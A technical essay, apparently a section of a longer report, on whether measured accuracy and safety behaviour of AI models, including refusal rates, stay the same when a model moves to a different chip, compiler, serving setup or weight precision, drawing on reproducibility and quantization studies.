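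Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, ten days after deploying it, although InfoQ puts the duration at almost two weeks. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints matched the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k step and worked with the XLA team to fix the compiler.

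Anthropic's evaluations missed the fault partly because their scores varied enough to hide a modest drop in quality. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on these evaluations, according to Winsome Marketing's blog. User reports were also hard to interpret because the three faults overlapped and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations in more places. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was more troubled by the apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one small piece of code. He pointed out that Anthropic's test for the compiler fault only printed the outputs. His criticism seems right, because the correct result of a top-k step is easy to calculate. A test that checked whether the result still included the most likely token could have caught the fault without anyone judging the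 quality of Claude's answers.

No chip had changed, and the compiler already contained the fault before Anthropic deployed its new code. A certificate that listed only the model, the chip and the compiler version would not have revealed the problem. The fault also affected a step after the model had computed its scores, so a finding about those scores could have remained true while users received worse answers.

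### Proving, checking or testing a compiler

The most ambitious way to establish trust in a compiler is to prove it correct, as Leroy did for CompCert. The proof covers every program that CompCert accepts, so users don't have to check each translation. But the proof depends on formal descriptions of particular processors. A processor with different instructions would need a new back end (the part of the compiler that generates instructions) and a proof that it is correct.

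An alternative is to leave the compiler unproved and check each translation. A separate program compares the source with the compiled result and accepts the result only if it can show that the two have the same meaning. The compiler can then be as complicated as its developers like. However, the checker may reject a correct translation because it cannot prove that it is correct. This approach would suit a portable model, because its owner has to translate it again for each new chip and could repeat the check each time.

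Such checks are at an early stage for neural networks. Chen and colleagues discuss one for MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers. The check supports a limited set of compiler steps and mainly looks for logic errors. They argue that it cannot solve their problem, because rounding differences often involve no logic error.

The third option is qualification, which relies on tests of the tool and evidence about how its developers built it. The 2005 evaluation of the AS/400 line was closest to this option. It covered the translator, which the separation of programs depended on. Qualification is practical for large commercial tools, and aviation has its own standard for it, DO-330. However, tests do not cover every program the tool may later translate. For example, XLA's fault surfaced only when Anthropic deployed new code.

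The work required for a new chip also differs between these methods. A proved compiler needs a new proof for the new instructions, but after that it can translate any number of models. A translation checker needs a description of the new instructions and then one successful check per model. Qualification requires new tests of whatever the tool's developers changed. Under all three methods, an assessor must still check premise 3 for each new chip.

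### Rewrites proved over the real numbers

Part of a compiler's work can be checked once for all chips. Before generating instructions, XLA applies rewrite rules, each of which replaces a piece of the graph with an equivalent but faster one. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that XLA's developers had not formally verified these rules. They relied on tests and sometimes restricted a rule to avoid difficult cases. One developer wrote "we cowardly refuse to think about it" in a source-code comment about such a case.

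TensorRight is a program that tries to prove such rules automatically for arrays of any size and any number of dimensions. One of its examples is a rule that holds for single rows but fails for grids, so a developer who tested it only on single rows would have accepted it. Given the row 9, 1, 2, 3, one side of the rule keeps the first half, 9, 1, and the other keeps every second number, 9, 2. Both sides then replace everything after the first number with zero, so both give 9, 0. In a grid, however, the zeroing step leaves the first row and first column unchanged. If 9, 1, 2, 3 is the top row of a grid, one side still has 9, 1 there and the other has 9, 2.

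TensorRight first calculates a number of dimensions high enough that a rule proved for every case up to that number also holds for all higher ones. It then uses an automatic solver to prove each of those cases. Arora and colleagues selected all 175 rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier, the part of the compiler that contains these rewrites. They could express 121 in TensorRight's language and proved 115, 108 of them in less than a second each. The best earlier system in their comparison could express 18 and prove 16, and only for arrays of fixed size.

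A language model would need some of the unproved rules. TensorRight cannot express the 29 rules that depend on how an array is laid out in memory, and it proved only one of the ten that involve advanced functions such as exponentials and logarithms. The proofs also apply only to the rules as Arora and colleagues rewrote them in TensorRight's language, so XLA's own version could still contain a programming mistake.

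More importantly for certification, TensorRight checks rules over the real numbers and ignores rounding. It treats two sums as equal if it can show that they add the same values, regardless of order. One rule that passes this check adds up two lists separately and then adds the totals, instead of joining the lists first. Suppose the lists are (1, 2^24) and (1, −2^24), whose exact sum is 2. In single precision, adding the joined list from left to right gives 0. Adding each list separately gives 16,777,216 and −16,777,215, so the rule changes the output from 0 to 1.

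TensorRight therefore cannot show that a compiler leaves outputs unchanged, but its proofs could help show that decisions stay the same. Suppose a verifier has proved that, in exact arithmetic, the chosen class always scores at least 0.01 higher than any other. If every rewrite is correct over the real numbers, the rewritten graph has the same margin in exact arithmetic. The chip will then make the same decisions as long as rounding changes each score by less than 0.005.

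An assessor would have to calculate that rounding error for the rewritten graph, because merging operators can change the number of terms in a sum and the size of the intermediate values. The proofs of the rewrite rules do not depend on any particular chip, so they would remain valid for the next one. They are the most portable evidence available for premise 3, but they cover only the first part of the compiler's work, so the back end would need its own evidence.

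### A weight estimator for helicopters

Airbus Helicopters has taken a small neural network from training to an aircraft computer. Helicopters have no sensor for their total weight, so operators add up cautious estimates for the fuel, crew, passengers and cargo. A network could estimate the weight from flight data instead, which would help with terrain warnings and deciding when to replace parts.

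Valot and colleagues trained their version in Keras using FP32. It reads 20 measurements at each of 16 moments and returns one number. They exported it to ONNX, but none of the open-source code generators they considered supported the model's main operator, so they rebuilt it by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, which generated C code. A conventional compiler, with optimization switched off, translated this code for the NXP T1042, an embedded processor.

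Because the network returns a number rather than a category, the engineers needed a tolerance. They took eight measures of accuracy, each with a limit set by the designers, and calculated how far the running model's output could differ from the trained model's without breaking any limit. The strictest limit was on the share of the variation in the true weights that the estimates explain. The trained model scored 0.841 and the minimum was 0.83, which left a tolerance of 0.008.

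They then compared outputs on 4,288 test samples. The first row of the table is for the model on the T1042, and the other rows are for simulations of different number formats on an Intel server.

| Arithmetic | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 on the T1042 | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| FP16 | 0.003 | Yes |
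| BF16 | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

On the T1042, the largest difference was more than 10,000 times smaller than the tolerance. A move to BF16 would void the certificate. The model might still meet its accuracy limits, because the tolerance is based on the worst-case effect of the differences.

Engineers could repeat this procedure on a new chip without knowing the true weights or the reasons for the accuracy limits, because the comparison needs only the trained model's stored outputs and the tolerance. But it covers only a sample of inputs. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may be insufficient for this purpose, and they leave a proof that the tolerance holds for other inputs to future research.

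In the follow-up paper, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) set a stricter requirement that the running model's output be bitwise identical to the trained model's. To make the network faster and keep its intermediate values within known ranges, they replaced several of its functions with a "clamp", which sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. They used interval bound propagation to check that those ranges fitted the number formats.

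They built nine versions for two processors, the T1042 and an ARM-based Texas Instruments chip, using three compilers and either floating-point or integer arithmetic. On the 2,110 test samples, eight of the nine gave exactly the trained model's outputs. The exception was an FP32 version for the T1042 in which the compiler had used fused multiply-add instructions. With a strict setting that disabled those instructions, the same compiler produced a version that matched the model. All four versions compiled with CompCert also matched, including those optimized for speed.

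The engineers had measured the trained model's average error as 1.9 percent of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight. Because the version on the aircraft computer produced matching outputs, they applied that result to it without repeating the accuracy analysis. A portable certificate would transfer a measurement to a new chip in the same way.

The engineers also used a qualified code generator, which let them skip some tests of the C code. The one failure occurred later, when the compiler translated that code into machine instructions. Qualifying the generator could not have prevented this, and the engineers found the failure only by comparing outputs on the actual processor.

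The outputs could be made equal here because the network was small and ran as simple loops on conventional processors. One compiler setting disabled fused multiply-adds. On an NVIDIA GPU, no setting changes the order in which the matrix unit adds numbers within a single instruction.

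## How a language model's output changes between chips

Moving a language model to a different GPU usually changes the text it writes. The scores for possible next tokens differ very slightly, which changes the chosen token only when the top two are almost tied. Long answers contain many near-ties, and after the first different token the model is continuing a different text.

### Twelve ways to run the same model

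Yuan and colleagues ran four language models in twelve configurations each, covering every combination of two chips (NVIDIA's A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32 requests processed together). With greedy decoding and exact arithmetic, each model would have produced the same text in all twelve.

In BF16, accuracy varied most for a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve configurations. The standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,000 tokens. On A100s, the model solved from 11 to 16 of the 30 problems, depending on GPU count and batch size. In FP32, it solved 13 in all six A100 configurations.

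AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point, although 99.6 percent of its answers differed somewhere between configurations. Most of the changes in wording therefore had little effect on the total score. The two models that do not write long working also varied less on AIME'24, with standard deviations of at most 2 points in accuracy and about 200 tokens in answer length.

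Even with FP32, 24 percent of one reasoning model's answers and 30 percent of the other's still differed between configurations on the hardest set of coding problems. The configurations vary the chip, the GPU count and the batch size together, so these totals do not show how much of the variation comes from the chip.

### Three chips with the same software

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues compared chips more directly in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. They ran three models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on a single A100, L40S or H100. Every machine used the same software versions, greedy decoding and a batch size of 32. The models answered four sets of questions, three in mathematics and one in science, which gave twelve combinations of model and question set.

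With ordinary BF16 inference, 31 to 100 percent of the problems, depending on the combination, produced different text on at least two of the chips. The texts diverged early, after an average of 65 to 208 tokens.

Changing the chip did not cause all of these differences. When Cooper and colleagues repeated a run on the same chip with a different random seed, up to 25 percent of the paired answers also differed. Greedy decoding ignores the seed, so they attribute this variation to how the requests were batched together. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a problem counted as different between chips if its answers differed in any of several comparisons.

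Cooper and colleagues also found a cause of divergence unrelated to arithmetic. The standard prompt for one model, Llama-3.2-3B, includes the current date, so when a series of tests ran past midnight, different chips received different prompts. Outputs then diverged on up to 37.6 percent of the problems in tests that otherwise showed no divergence. This is a failure of premise 5, and an assessor could easily have blamed the hardware for it. The reported results all use a fixed date.

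A software update can matter as much as a new chip. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya ranks the causes of numerical differences roughly by size: number format, then the routine that computes attention (the step in which a model combines information from different tokens), then the chip model. Batch size and the number of GPUs have smaller effects. On an A100, moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA software changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent. Two A100s from different cloud companies, with the same software and settings, gave identical bits. A certificate for exact outputs can therefore specify a chip model rather than an individual card, but it must also specify the software.

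### Decision margins and hardware shifts

Cooper and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the decision margin with the hardware shift, which is how much that margin changes when the model moves to another chip. The chosen token can change only if the shift reduces the margin by more than its original size.

They measure both in nats, a logarithmic unit. A token that leads another by 1 nat is about 2.7 times as probable, and one that leads by 0.1 nats is about 11 percent more probable. In the earlier example, "have" led "know" by 0.0002 nats in one run and "know" led by 0.125 nats in the other, so the margin shifted by about 0.125 nats. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one score may have been enough to change the answer.

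Most decisions are much safer than this. Over 2.6 million tokens, the median margin was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model. About 1 percent of positions had a margin below 0.1 nats, and about 1 in 10,000 had one below 0.001. For small margins, the share of positions below a given margin is roughly proportional to that margin, with a constant between 0.06 and 0.17 per nat.

Taking 0.1 per nat as a typical figure, the chance that a token changes is

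**p = ½ × 0.1 × shift**

The factor of one half is there because a shift is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it. In BF16 the median shift between chips was 0.063 nats, so p is ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 = 0.00315, or about 0.3 percent per token. An answer of L tokens stays the same only if none of its tokens changes, so the chance that it diverges is

**1 − (1 − p)^L**

For 200 tokens this is 1 − 0.99685^200, or about 47 percent. The table shows the same calculation for a shift of 0.000018 nats, the median shift between an A100 and an L40S in FP32 arithmetic.

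| | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Median shift | 0.063 nats | 0.000018 nats |
| Chance that a token changes | 0.3% | 0.00009% |
| Chance that a 200-token answer diverges | 47% | 0.02% |
| Chance that a 10,000-token answer diverges | Almost 100% | 0.9% |

These figures are rough. Using 0.06 per nat instead of 0.1 lowers the chance for a 200-token BF16 answer to about 32 percent, and using 0.17 raises it to 66 percent. The figures also rely on the median shift, but because p is proportional to the shift, the formula should use the mean, which a few large shifts can raise well above the median. Finally, the formula assumes that margins and shifts are independent.

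Cooper and colleagues repeated the calculation with the full range of measured shifts instead of the median. In the 18 cases where answers diverged, the predicted rate was typically 1.5 times the measured one, which is close given that the measured rates ran from 0.08 to 100 percent. The margins at the points of divergence also fit the explanation. Their median was 0.125 nats in BF16 and less than 0.0001 nats in FP32.

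Greater precision therefore reduces the number of tokens that change, but the number reaches zero only if the shift does. If the shifts become ten times smaller, a tenth as many tokens change. The earlier condition for proofs, m > 2e, can guarantee a particular decision because the margin is known in advance. A language model's margins aren't known until it generates the tokens, and some will be tiny.

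### Storing in BF16 and computing in FP32

Yuan and colleagues proposed a fix called LayerCast. Running a model entirely in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, so LayerCast stores the weights of the linear layers in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights, and these layers do most of a language model's arithmetic. LayerCast uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32.

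In the tests by Cooper and colleagues, LayerCast cut divergence between chips to at most 0.51 percent of problems, and to zero in seven of the twelve combinations. It makes the shifts small but does not remove them, because it still calls NVIDIA's multiplication library, which uses different routines on different chips. None of the seven test multiplications gave identical bits on all three chips. When two chips gave different results for a multiplication, 88 to 99 percent of the output numbers differed.

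LayerCast makes a change of chip less likely to alter a model's answers, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer will stay the same. A certificate that required bitwise identical outputs would be void as soon as the model moved to a new chip.

### A fixed order for every sum

Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse, a system designed to produce identical bits in the linear layers. It also stores weights in BF16 and computes in FP32, but it replaces NVIDIA's multiplication routines with its own, written in Triton, a language for GPU programs.

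The first rule is to use only the standard FP32 fused multiply-add, which returns the same bits on every chip that follows IEEE 754. When Cooper and colleagues instead ran nine test multiplications in TF32 on the matrix units of an A100, an L40S and an H100, none gave the same result on all three chips. The A100 and L40S matched on all nine because they use the same matrix instruction, while the H100 uses a different one.

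This rule is easy to break by accident. PyTorch has a setting that turns TF32 off, and every machine in the experiment used it. The setting does not affect programs written in Triton, which use TF32 unless the programmer turns it off for each operation. An assessor who relied on the PyTorch setting would have recorded the wrong arithmetic.

The second rule bans autotuning, in which software times several versions of a routine on the machine at hand and keeps the fastest. With the same 72 versions to choose from, autotuning picked the same one on all three chips for only three of nine multiplications. Repeating the search on one A100 changed the choice for one of the nine, because two versions were almost equally fast. ReproFuse chooses a version based only on the dimensions of the multiplication. For the multiplications in the tested models, its choices were 1.4 percent slower at the median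 than the fastest version found, and 22 percent slower in the worst case.

The third rule fixes how the chip divides a long sum. When a model generates text, each multiplication produces few outputs, so a routine keeps the chip busy by splitting each sum into segments that different parts of the chip add at the same time. Many routines then combine the segment totals in whatever order they finish. In 50 runs on one chip, this usually gave 50 different results. ReproFuse always combines the totals in the same order, which was slightly faster.

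The number of segments also has to be the same on every chip. A common rule sets this number based on how many processors the chip has. For one multiplication, that rule gave 2 segments on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100. ReproFuse makes the number depend only on how many products are being added. If its rule gives four segments for 4,096 products, every chip adds products 1 to 1,024 in order, does the same for each of the other three segments, and then adds the four totals in order.

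The fourth rule is that the order must not depend on how many requests share the batch. ReproFuse follows this rule for up to 64 rows of input. At 65, it switches to a routine designed for larger inputs, and the bits change. A certificate for exact outputs would have to state that limit.

With all four rules applied, the seven test multiplications gave identical bits on all three chips. Complete answers matched in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and question set.

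### The answer that still differed

In the remaining combination, the H100 produced different text from the other two chips on one problem, though the final answer was the same. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the model's first layer. The linear layer there gave identical bits on all three chips, but the attention step that followed did not, because ReproFuse leaves attention to the surrounding software, which used a different routine on the H100. The attention results differed by about 0.00000006, and later layers enlarged the difference.

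At one token, the two best scores were then exactly equal on the H100, while on the A100 and L40S one of them led by 0.0000038 nats. The software breaks ties by choosing the token with the lower number in the model's vocabulary, so the H100 run produced the other token. This was the only token that changed among the 381,426 in that combination.

Two chips can produce the same text even when their scores differ. The margins were identical at 98.4 percent of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6 percent between those chips and the H100. Almost all the H100's answers still matched because the remaining shifts were smaller than the margins. On the H100, ReproFuse as a whole therefore gives the same kind of assurance as LayerCast, with smaller shifts.

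Attention can produce different results even on the same chip. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's GH200, repeating a BF16 computation gave identical bits at only 30 percent of positions. PyTorch's setting for deterministic results did not help. The cause was an attention routine in one of NVIDIA's libraries. Disabling it made every position match and did not slow the model.

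### The price of leaving out the matrix units

ReproFuse avoids the matrix units because NVIDIA does not publish their exact arithmetic, and software cannot control the order of additions within a single matrix instruction. The matrix units are also the fastest part of the chip, so avoiding them makes ReproFuse slower. Its multiplications take 2.4 times as long as TF32 on the matrix units when the model generates text, and 5.6 times as long when it processes the prompt. Matrix units generally process BF16 faster than TF32, so the slowdown relative to ordinary BF16 inference is probably larger for prompts. For generated text, the time needed to fetch the weights from memory matters more, and ReproFuse also fetches them in BF16.

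In complete tests, ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, which also avoids the matrix units. ReproFuse was faster mainly because LayerCast writes out an FP32 copy of the weights and then reads that copy.

The H100 is more powerful than the L40S for ordinary AI work, but for one model the L40S was faster in four of the five kinds of linear layer. Without its matrix units, the H100 has a lower peak speed than the L40S, and the small multiplications did not keep all of the H100's processors busy.

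ReproFuse's FP32 arithmetic gives different outputs from ordinary BF16 inference, so measurements made in BF16 would not automatically apply to a model run under ReproFuse. An assessor would have to evaluate the model under ReproFuse's rules from the start.

### The same request in a different batch

Most work on reproducible inference addresses variation caused by server load, a narrower problem than a change of chip. A server groups requests that arrive together, and the size of the group can affect which routine it uses and how that routine divides its sums. The same request can therefore get different answers when the server is quiet and when it is busy. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that this is the main reason language-model services give varying answers. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the company added that services running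 on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

*CoRun* (2026) calls a routine batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of which other requests are in the batch and where it is placed among them. Thinking Machines achieved this by fixing how each routine divides its sums. The developers of SGLang, a serving program, then built a new mode on those routines. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), they sent the same prompt 50 times in batches of different sizes. The ordinary mode produced three or four different outputs, and the new mode produced one.

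Estimates of how much reproducibility slows a model down vary widely. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34 percent, compared with 62 percent for the Thinking Machines version. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request needing a reproducible answer could cut a whole server's output by 56 percent, because every request in the batch had to use the slower routines. It instead proposes generating text quickly, checking it against a replay in a fixed order, and going back wherever the two differ. More recent systems seem to have reduced the slowdown considerably. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead, and *Detent* (2026) reports nearly normal speed.

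Batch invariance removes one way premise 5 can fail and makes measurements on a given chip repeatable, but it does not ensure the same result on another chip. Batch-invariant routines in BF16 normally use the matrix units, so an A100 and an H100 can give different answers even when each chip's answer is repeatable.

| Method | Same output in any batch | Same output on another chip |
|---|---|---|
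| Ordinary BF16 | No | Rarely, for long answers |
| LayerCast | Text almost always, bits not guaranteed | Text almost always, bits rarely |
| Batch-invariant BF16 routines | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| ReproFuse | Yes, for up to 64 rows | Linear layers yes, on three NVIDIA chips |

Large models add another problem because one sum may be divided among several GPUs, and Cooper and colleagues used only one GPU. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes* keeps the order of addition the same when the number of GPUs changes, so a complete solution would probably have to combine its method with ReproFuse's rules.

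### Chips from other companies

All three chips in the ReproFuse experiment came from NVIDIA. Cooper and colleagues argue that the method should work on any chip that implements the standard multiply-add correctly, but they describe testing it on other companies' chips as an open problem. Those companies also supply their own compilers, which might reorder or merge operations.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tested three NVIDIA chips and one from Huawei, the Ascend 910. They ran each of four models 50 times in BF16, with different questions in the batch, and recorded how much each token's probability varied. The variation was almost the same on all four chips. It was largest for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and very small near 0 and 1.

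This pattern follows from softmax. When only two tokens are in contention and one has probability q, a small shift in the margin changes q by about q × (1 − q) × shift. A shift of 0.063 nats changes a probability of 0.5 by about 0.016, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.0006. If the software draws tokens at random, the shift changes each token's chance of being chosen even when the ranking stays the same.

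Fu and colleagues found that scores varied by similar amounts on Huawei's Ascend and NVIDIA's A100, which suggests that the Ascend is no less stable. They did not compare the outputs of one chip with those of the other, and the two could vary by equal amounts around different scores. An assessor therefore cannot tell from this result whether an answer produced on one chip would be the same on the other.

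vLLM, another popular serving program, also has a batch-invariant mode. According to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*, the mode runs on certain NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and vLLM has a separate version for some Huawei chips. In this mode, output is guaranteed to be the same for any batch size and order of requests, but output on an AMD chip isn't guaranteed to match output on an NVIDIA one.

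### Closer to a complete abstract machine

The Machine Interface carried programs to new processors because it defined their operations, but StableHLO does not define a single correct result for a matrix multiplication. ReproFuse's rules do so for linear layers. Under these rules, the dimensions of a multiplication determine every multiply-add and the order in which they are performed, so the same inputs have exactly one correct result, down to the bit.

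If an IR included such rules, premise 1 would hold in its strictest form for those layers. Premise 4 would then require only that the new chip implement FP32 multiply-add as IEEE 754 specifies. That is a much better assumption than one about the undocumented behaviour of a matrix unit, because the standard is public and chip makers can design to it. An assessor could also store some inputs with their correct outputs and check a new chip against them, as Cooper and colleagues did with their seven multiplications.

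Several parts of a language model would still need equally exact definitions, including attention, normalization (which rescales the numbers between layers) and the exponential function in softmax. Cankaya found that NVIDIA's chips compute exponentials from built-in tables that differ between chip designs, and that the results can differ from the correctly rounded value by up to two units in the last place. An IR could instead define the exponential as a fixed sequence of multiply-adds. It would also need a rule for ties, since the one token that changed in the ReproFuse experiment depended on how a tie was resolved.

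The compiler would have to respect all of this. Cooper and colleagues found that several settings in their routines, such as the size of the blocks a chip works on, did not affect the results. But they observed this in one version of Triton, and Triton's specification does not guarantee it. ReproFuse's routines therefore happen to compile faithfully today, whereas an abstract machine would require every future compiler to compile them faithfully. Researchers have started to work on this. *Vosti* (2026) is about specifying and verifying deterministic inference, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) is about compilers that enforce bit-level behaviour.

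Cankaya shows that exact definitions can also be used for emulation. A program running on ordinary CPUs reproduced, bit for bit, the internal values that four NVIDIA chips had computed for a four-billion-parameter model, including the results from their matrix units. With such an emulator, an assessor could reproduce the certified outputs long after the original chip was no longer available, and compare a new chip's outputs with them. However, emulation is far too slow for serving users, and it would not make the new chip's outputs match the certified ones.

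ReproFuse restricts a model to arithmetic that the A100, L40S and H100 all perform identically. IBM's customers could restrict a program in a similar way by setting CodeGenTarget=Common, which limited it to features that every supported machine had and made it somewhat slower. The restriction slows an AI model much more, because much of each new chip generation's extra speed is in the matrix units, which the restricted model cannot use.

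## Whether measured safety behaviour survives a change of chip

Most operators will want the speed of the matrix units, so their language models will usually write different text after moving to a new chip. But a model can refuse the same requests in different words, so a certificate for a refusal rate might still hold.

### What a refusal rate is evidence about

To measure a refusal rate, an assessor runs the model on a set of harmful requests, and a judge, usually another language model, labels each reply. The result is a measurement of the configuration that produced the replies. The rate cannot satisfy premise 2 for an IR that does not specify rounding, because such an IR allows more than one set of replies.

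A reference implementation, a program that computes exactly what the IR specifies, including every rounding step, would let an assessor measure the refusal rate once and treat the result as evidence about the graph itself. As with the helicopter weight estimator, the finding would carry over wherever a new chip's output matched the reference, and only the replies that differed would need new labels.

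*Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) came close to this with a four-billion-parameter model that made yes-or-no decisions on 204,204 records about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions. In strict FP32, its decisions on an H100, an RTX 4090 and AMD's MI350X all matched those of an FP64 reference. Strict FP32 took 7.55 times as much H100 time as BF16, partly because of a different attention routine. That is slow for serving users but may be acceptable for an assessment.

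### Same text, same verdict, same rate

A certificate could guarantee that, on a new chip, a model will write the same text, get the same verdict on each prompt, or get each verdict at the same rate over many prompts. If the text is the same, the verdicts will be too, provided the judge is consistent, and if the verdicts are the same, so is the rate. But different texts can get the same verdict, and the rate can stay the same even when verdicts on individual prompts change.

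Suppose a model complies with 100 of 1,000 harmful requests on the old chip. On the new chip, it refuses 20 of those but complies with 20 that it previously refused. The compliance rate is 10 percent on both chips, although 40 responses have switched between compliance and refusal. A certificate for the rate would still be valid, but one stating that the model refuses certain listed requests might not be.

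*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured all three kinds of agreement. Kaya gave 562 harmful requests to three small chat models and to copies of them with weights rounded to 8 bits. Each time, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, which makes refusal harder and puts many replies close to the boundary between refusing and complying.

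| Model | Replies with identical text | Verdicts that changed | Change in the rate of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 9.6% | +0.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 10.1% | −1.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 7% | 3.0% | −1.2 points |

None of the three changes in rate was statistically distinguishable from zero. All the runs used one Apple computer, so the table shows the effect of a small change to the weights, not of a change of chip. It does show that a rate can stay roughly level while up to a tenth of the verdicts change.

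Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that the default goal should be to keep the meaning of replies and the frequency of each kind of output stable across seeds, hardware and batches, rather than to reproduce identical bits. That is the relevant standard for a certified refusal rate.

### Measurements on different chips

Few studies directly compare refusal rates on different chips. The closest large experiment, in Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), measured how often models made up answers. It gave models a set of documents and asked some questions that the documents could not answer, such as questions about people who did not appear in them. With greedy decoding, the fabrication rates of seven models differed by 0.3 to 2.6 points between NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI300X.

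Qwen3 235B showed the largest gap, fabricating 22.8 percent of these answers on the H200 and 20.2 percent on the MI300X. But two H200 servers also differed, at 24.0 and 21.6 percent. Roig concludes that the hardware does not meaningfully affect results. That conclusion is reasonable for choosing a chip but too broad for a certificate with a tight limit, because this much variation between servers could hide a real chip effect of one or two percentage points.

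Another model, DeepSeek V3.1, fabricated 6.4 percent of these answers on the H200 and 14.4 percent on the MI300X. Roig suspects the serving software caused the difference, since the two platforms ran versions of vLLM from about two months apart. Even if it did, an operator who moved this model from the H200 system to the MI300X system would have more than doubled its fabrication rate.

In Zhang and Chu's experiment, the H100 changed 586 individual decisions in BF16 relative to the FP64 reference, and the MI350X changed 554. The overlap they report implies that the two chips disagreed with each other on about 600 of the 204,204 records, or 0.3 percent. In TF32, the H100 changed 41 decisions and the RTX 4090 changed 39, with only about 22 in common.

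They also checked whether the model treated groups of people differently, for example by selecting men and women at rates more than 5 points apart. TF32 changed none of these results in the planned tests. But when they weighted the records to represent the whole population, one gap moved from 4.999 points to 5.01 on one chip and 5.03 on the other, just over the limit. Each decision depended on a single pair of scores, with no generated text. Small differences have more chances to matter in a refusal test, because the judge labels a whole reply.

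*Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests caution about longer outputs. It reports tests of two diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps. Across GPUs, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.24 points on three sets of multiple-choice questions, but 2.2 points for one model on a set of programming problems.

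Changing the batch size on one chip is a useful substitute for changing the chip, because it also alters the order in which the chip adds numbers. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) initially found that batch conditions changed 0.51 percent of automated safety labels for three small models. A manual review of 63 apparent changes confirmed only 17, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16 percent. In a larger test of 15 models, between 0 and 2.39 percent of safety labels changed, depending on the model. Of those changes, 159 were towards refusal and 81 towards compliance.

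Kadadekar then reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed earlier. On an H100, vLLM's ordinary mode changed 22 of the labels again, and its batch-invariant mode changed none. This is good evidence that the arithmetic caused those changes. A new chip can also change how many digits the matrix unit carries, so it may well change more labels than a new batch size does.

### Lower-precision weights

Operators often compress a model's weights when they move it to different hardware. Compression changes the weights, so its effect on safety is separate from the effect of running the same weights on another chip, and can be much larger.

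When Kaya rounded the weights to 4 bits, the share of harmful replies that Qwen2.5-3B continued rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training, fell from 45.0 to 34.8 percent. The rounded Llama also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not simply become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either test.

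Random changes to the weights, of the same size as the 4-bit rounding errors, had an average effect close to zero, so the effect of the rounding depended on the particular errors. Another 4-bit method, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, did not significantly change either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B, so a certificate for "the 4-bit version" of a model would be too vague.

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) describes two 8-bit versions of the ResNet-50 image classifier, made with the same compression recipe but calibrated on different sample images. The two versions disagreed on 3.4 percent of inputs.

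Ordinary quality tests can miss such changes. Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. In nine of them, text quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst case was a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points.

### The same chip with a different sampler or server

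Premise 5 can fail without any change to the chip or the weights, most simply when the sampler changes. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compares greedy decoding with random sampling for two models on three sets of prompts that the models should refuse. Sampling lowered the refusal rate in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 4.4 points. A certificate based on greedy decoding would therefore overstate how often a service that uses random sampling refuses such prompts.

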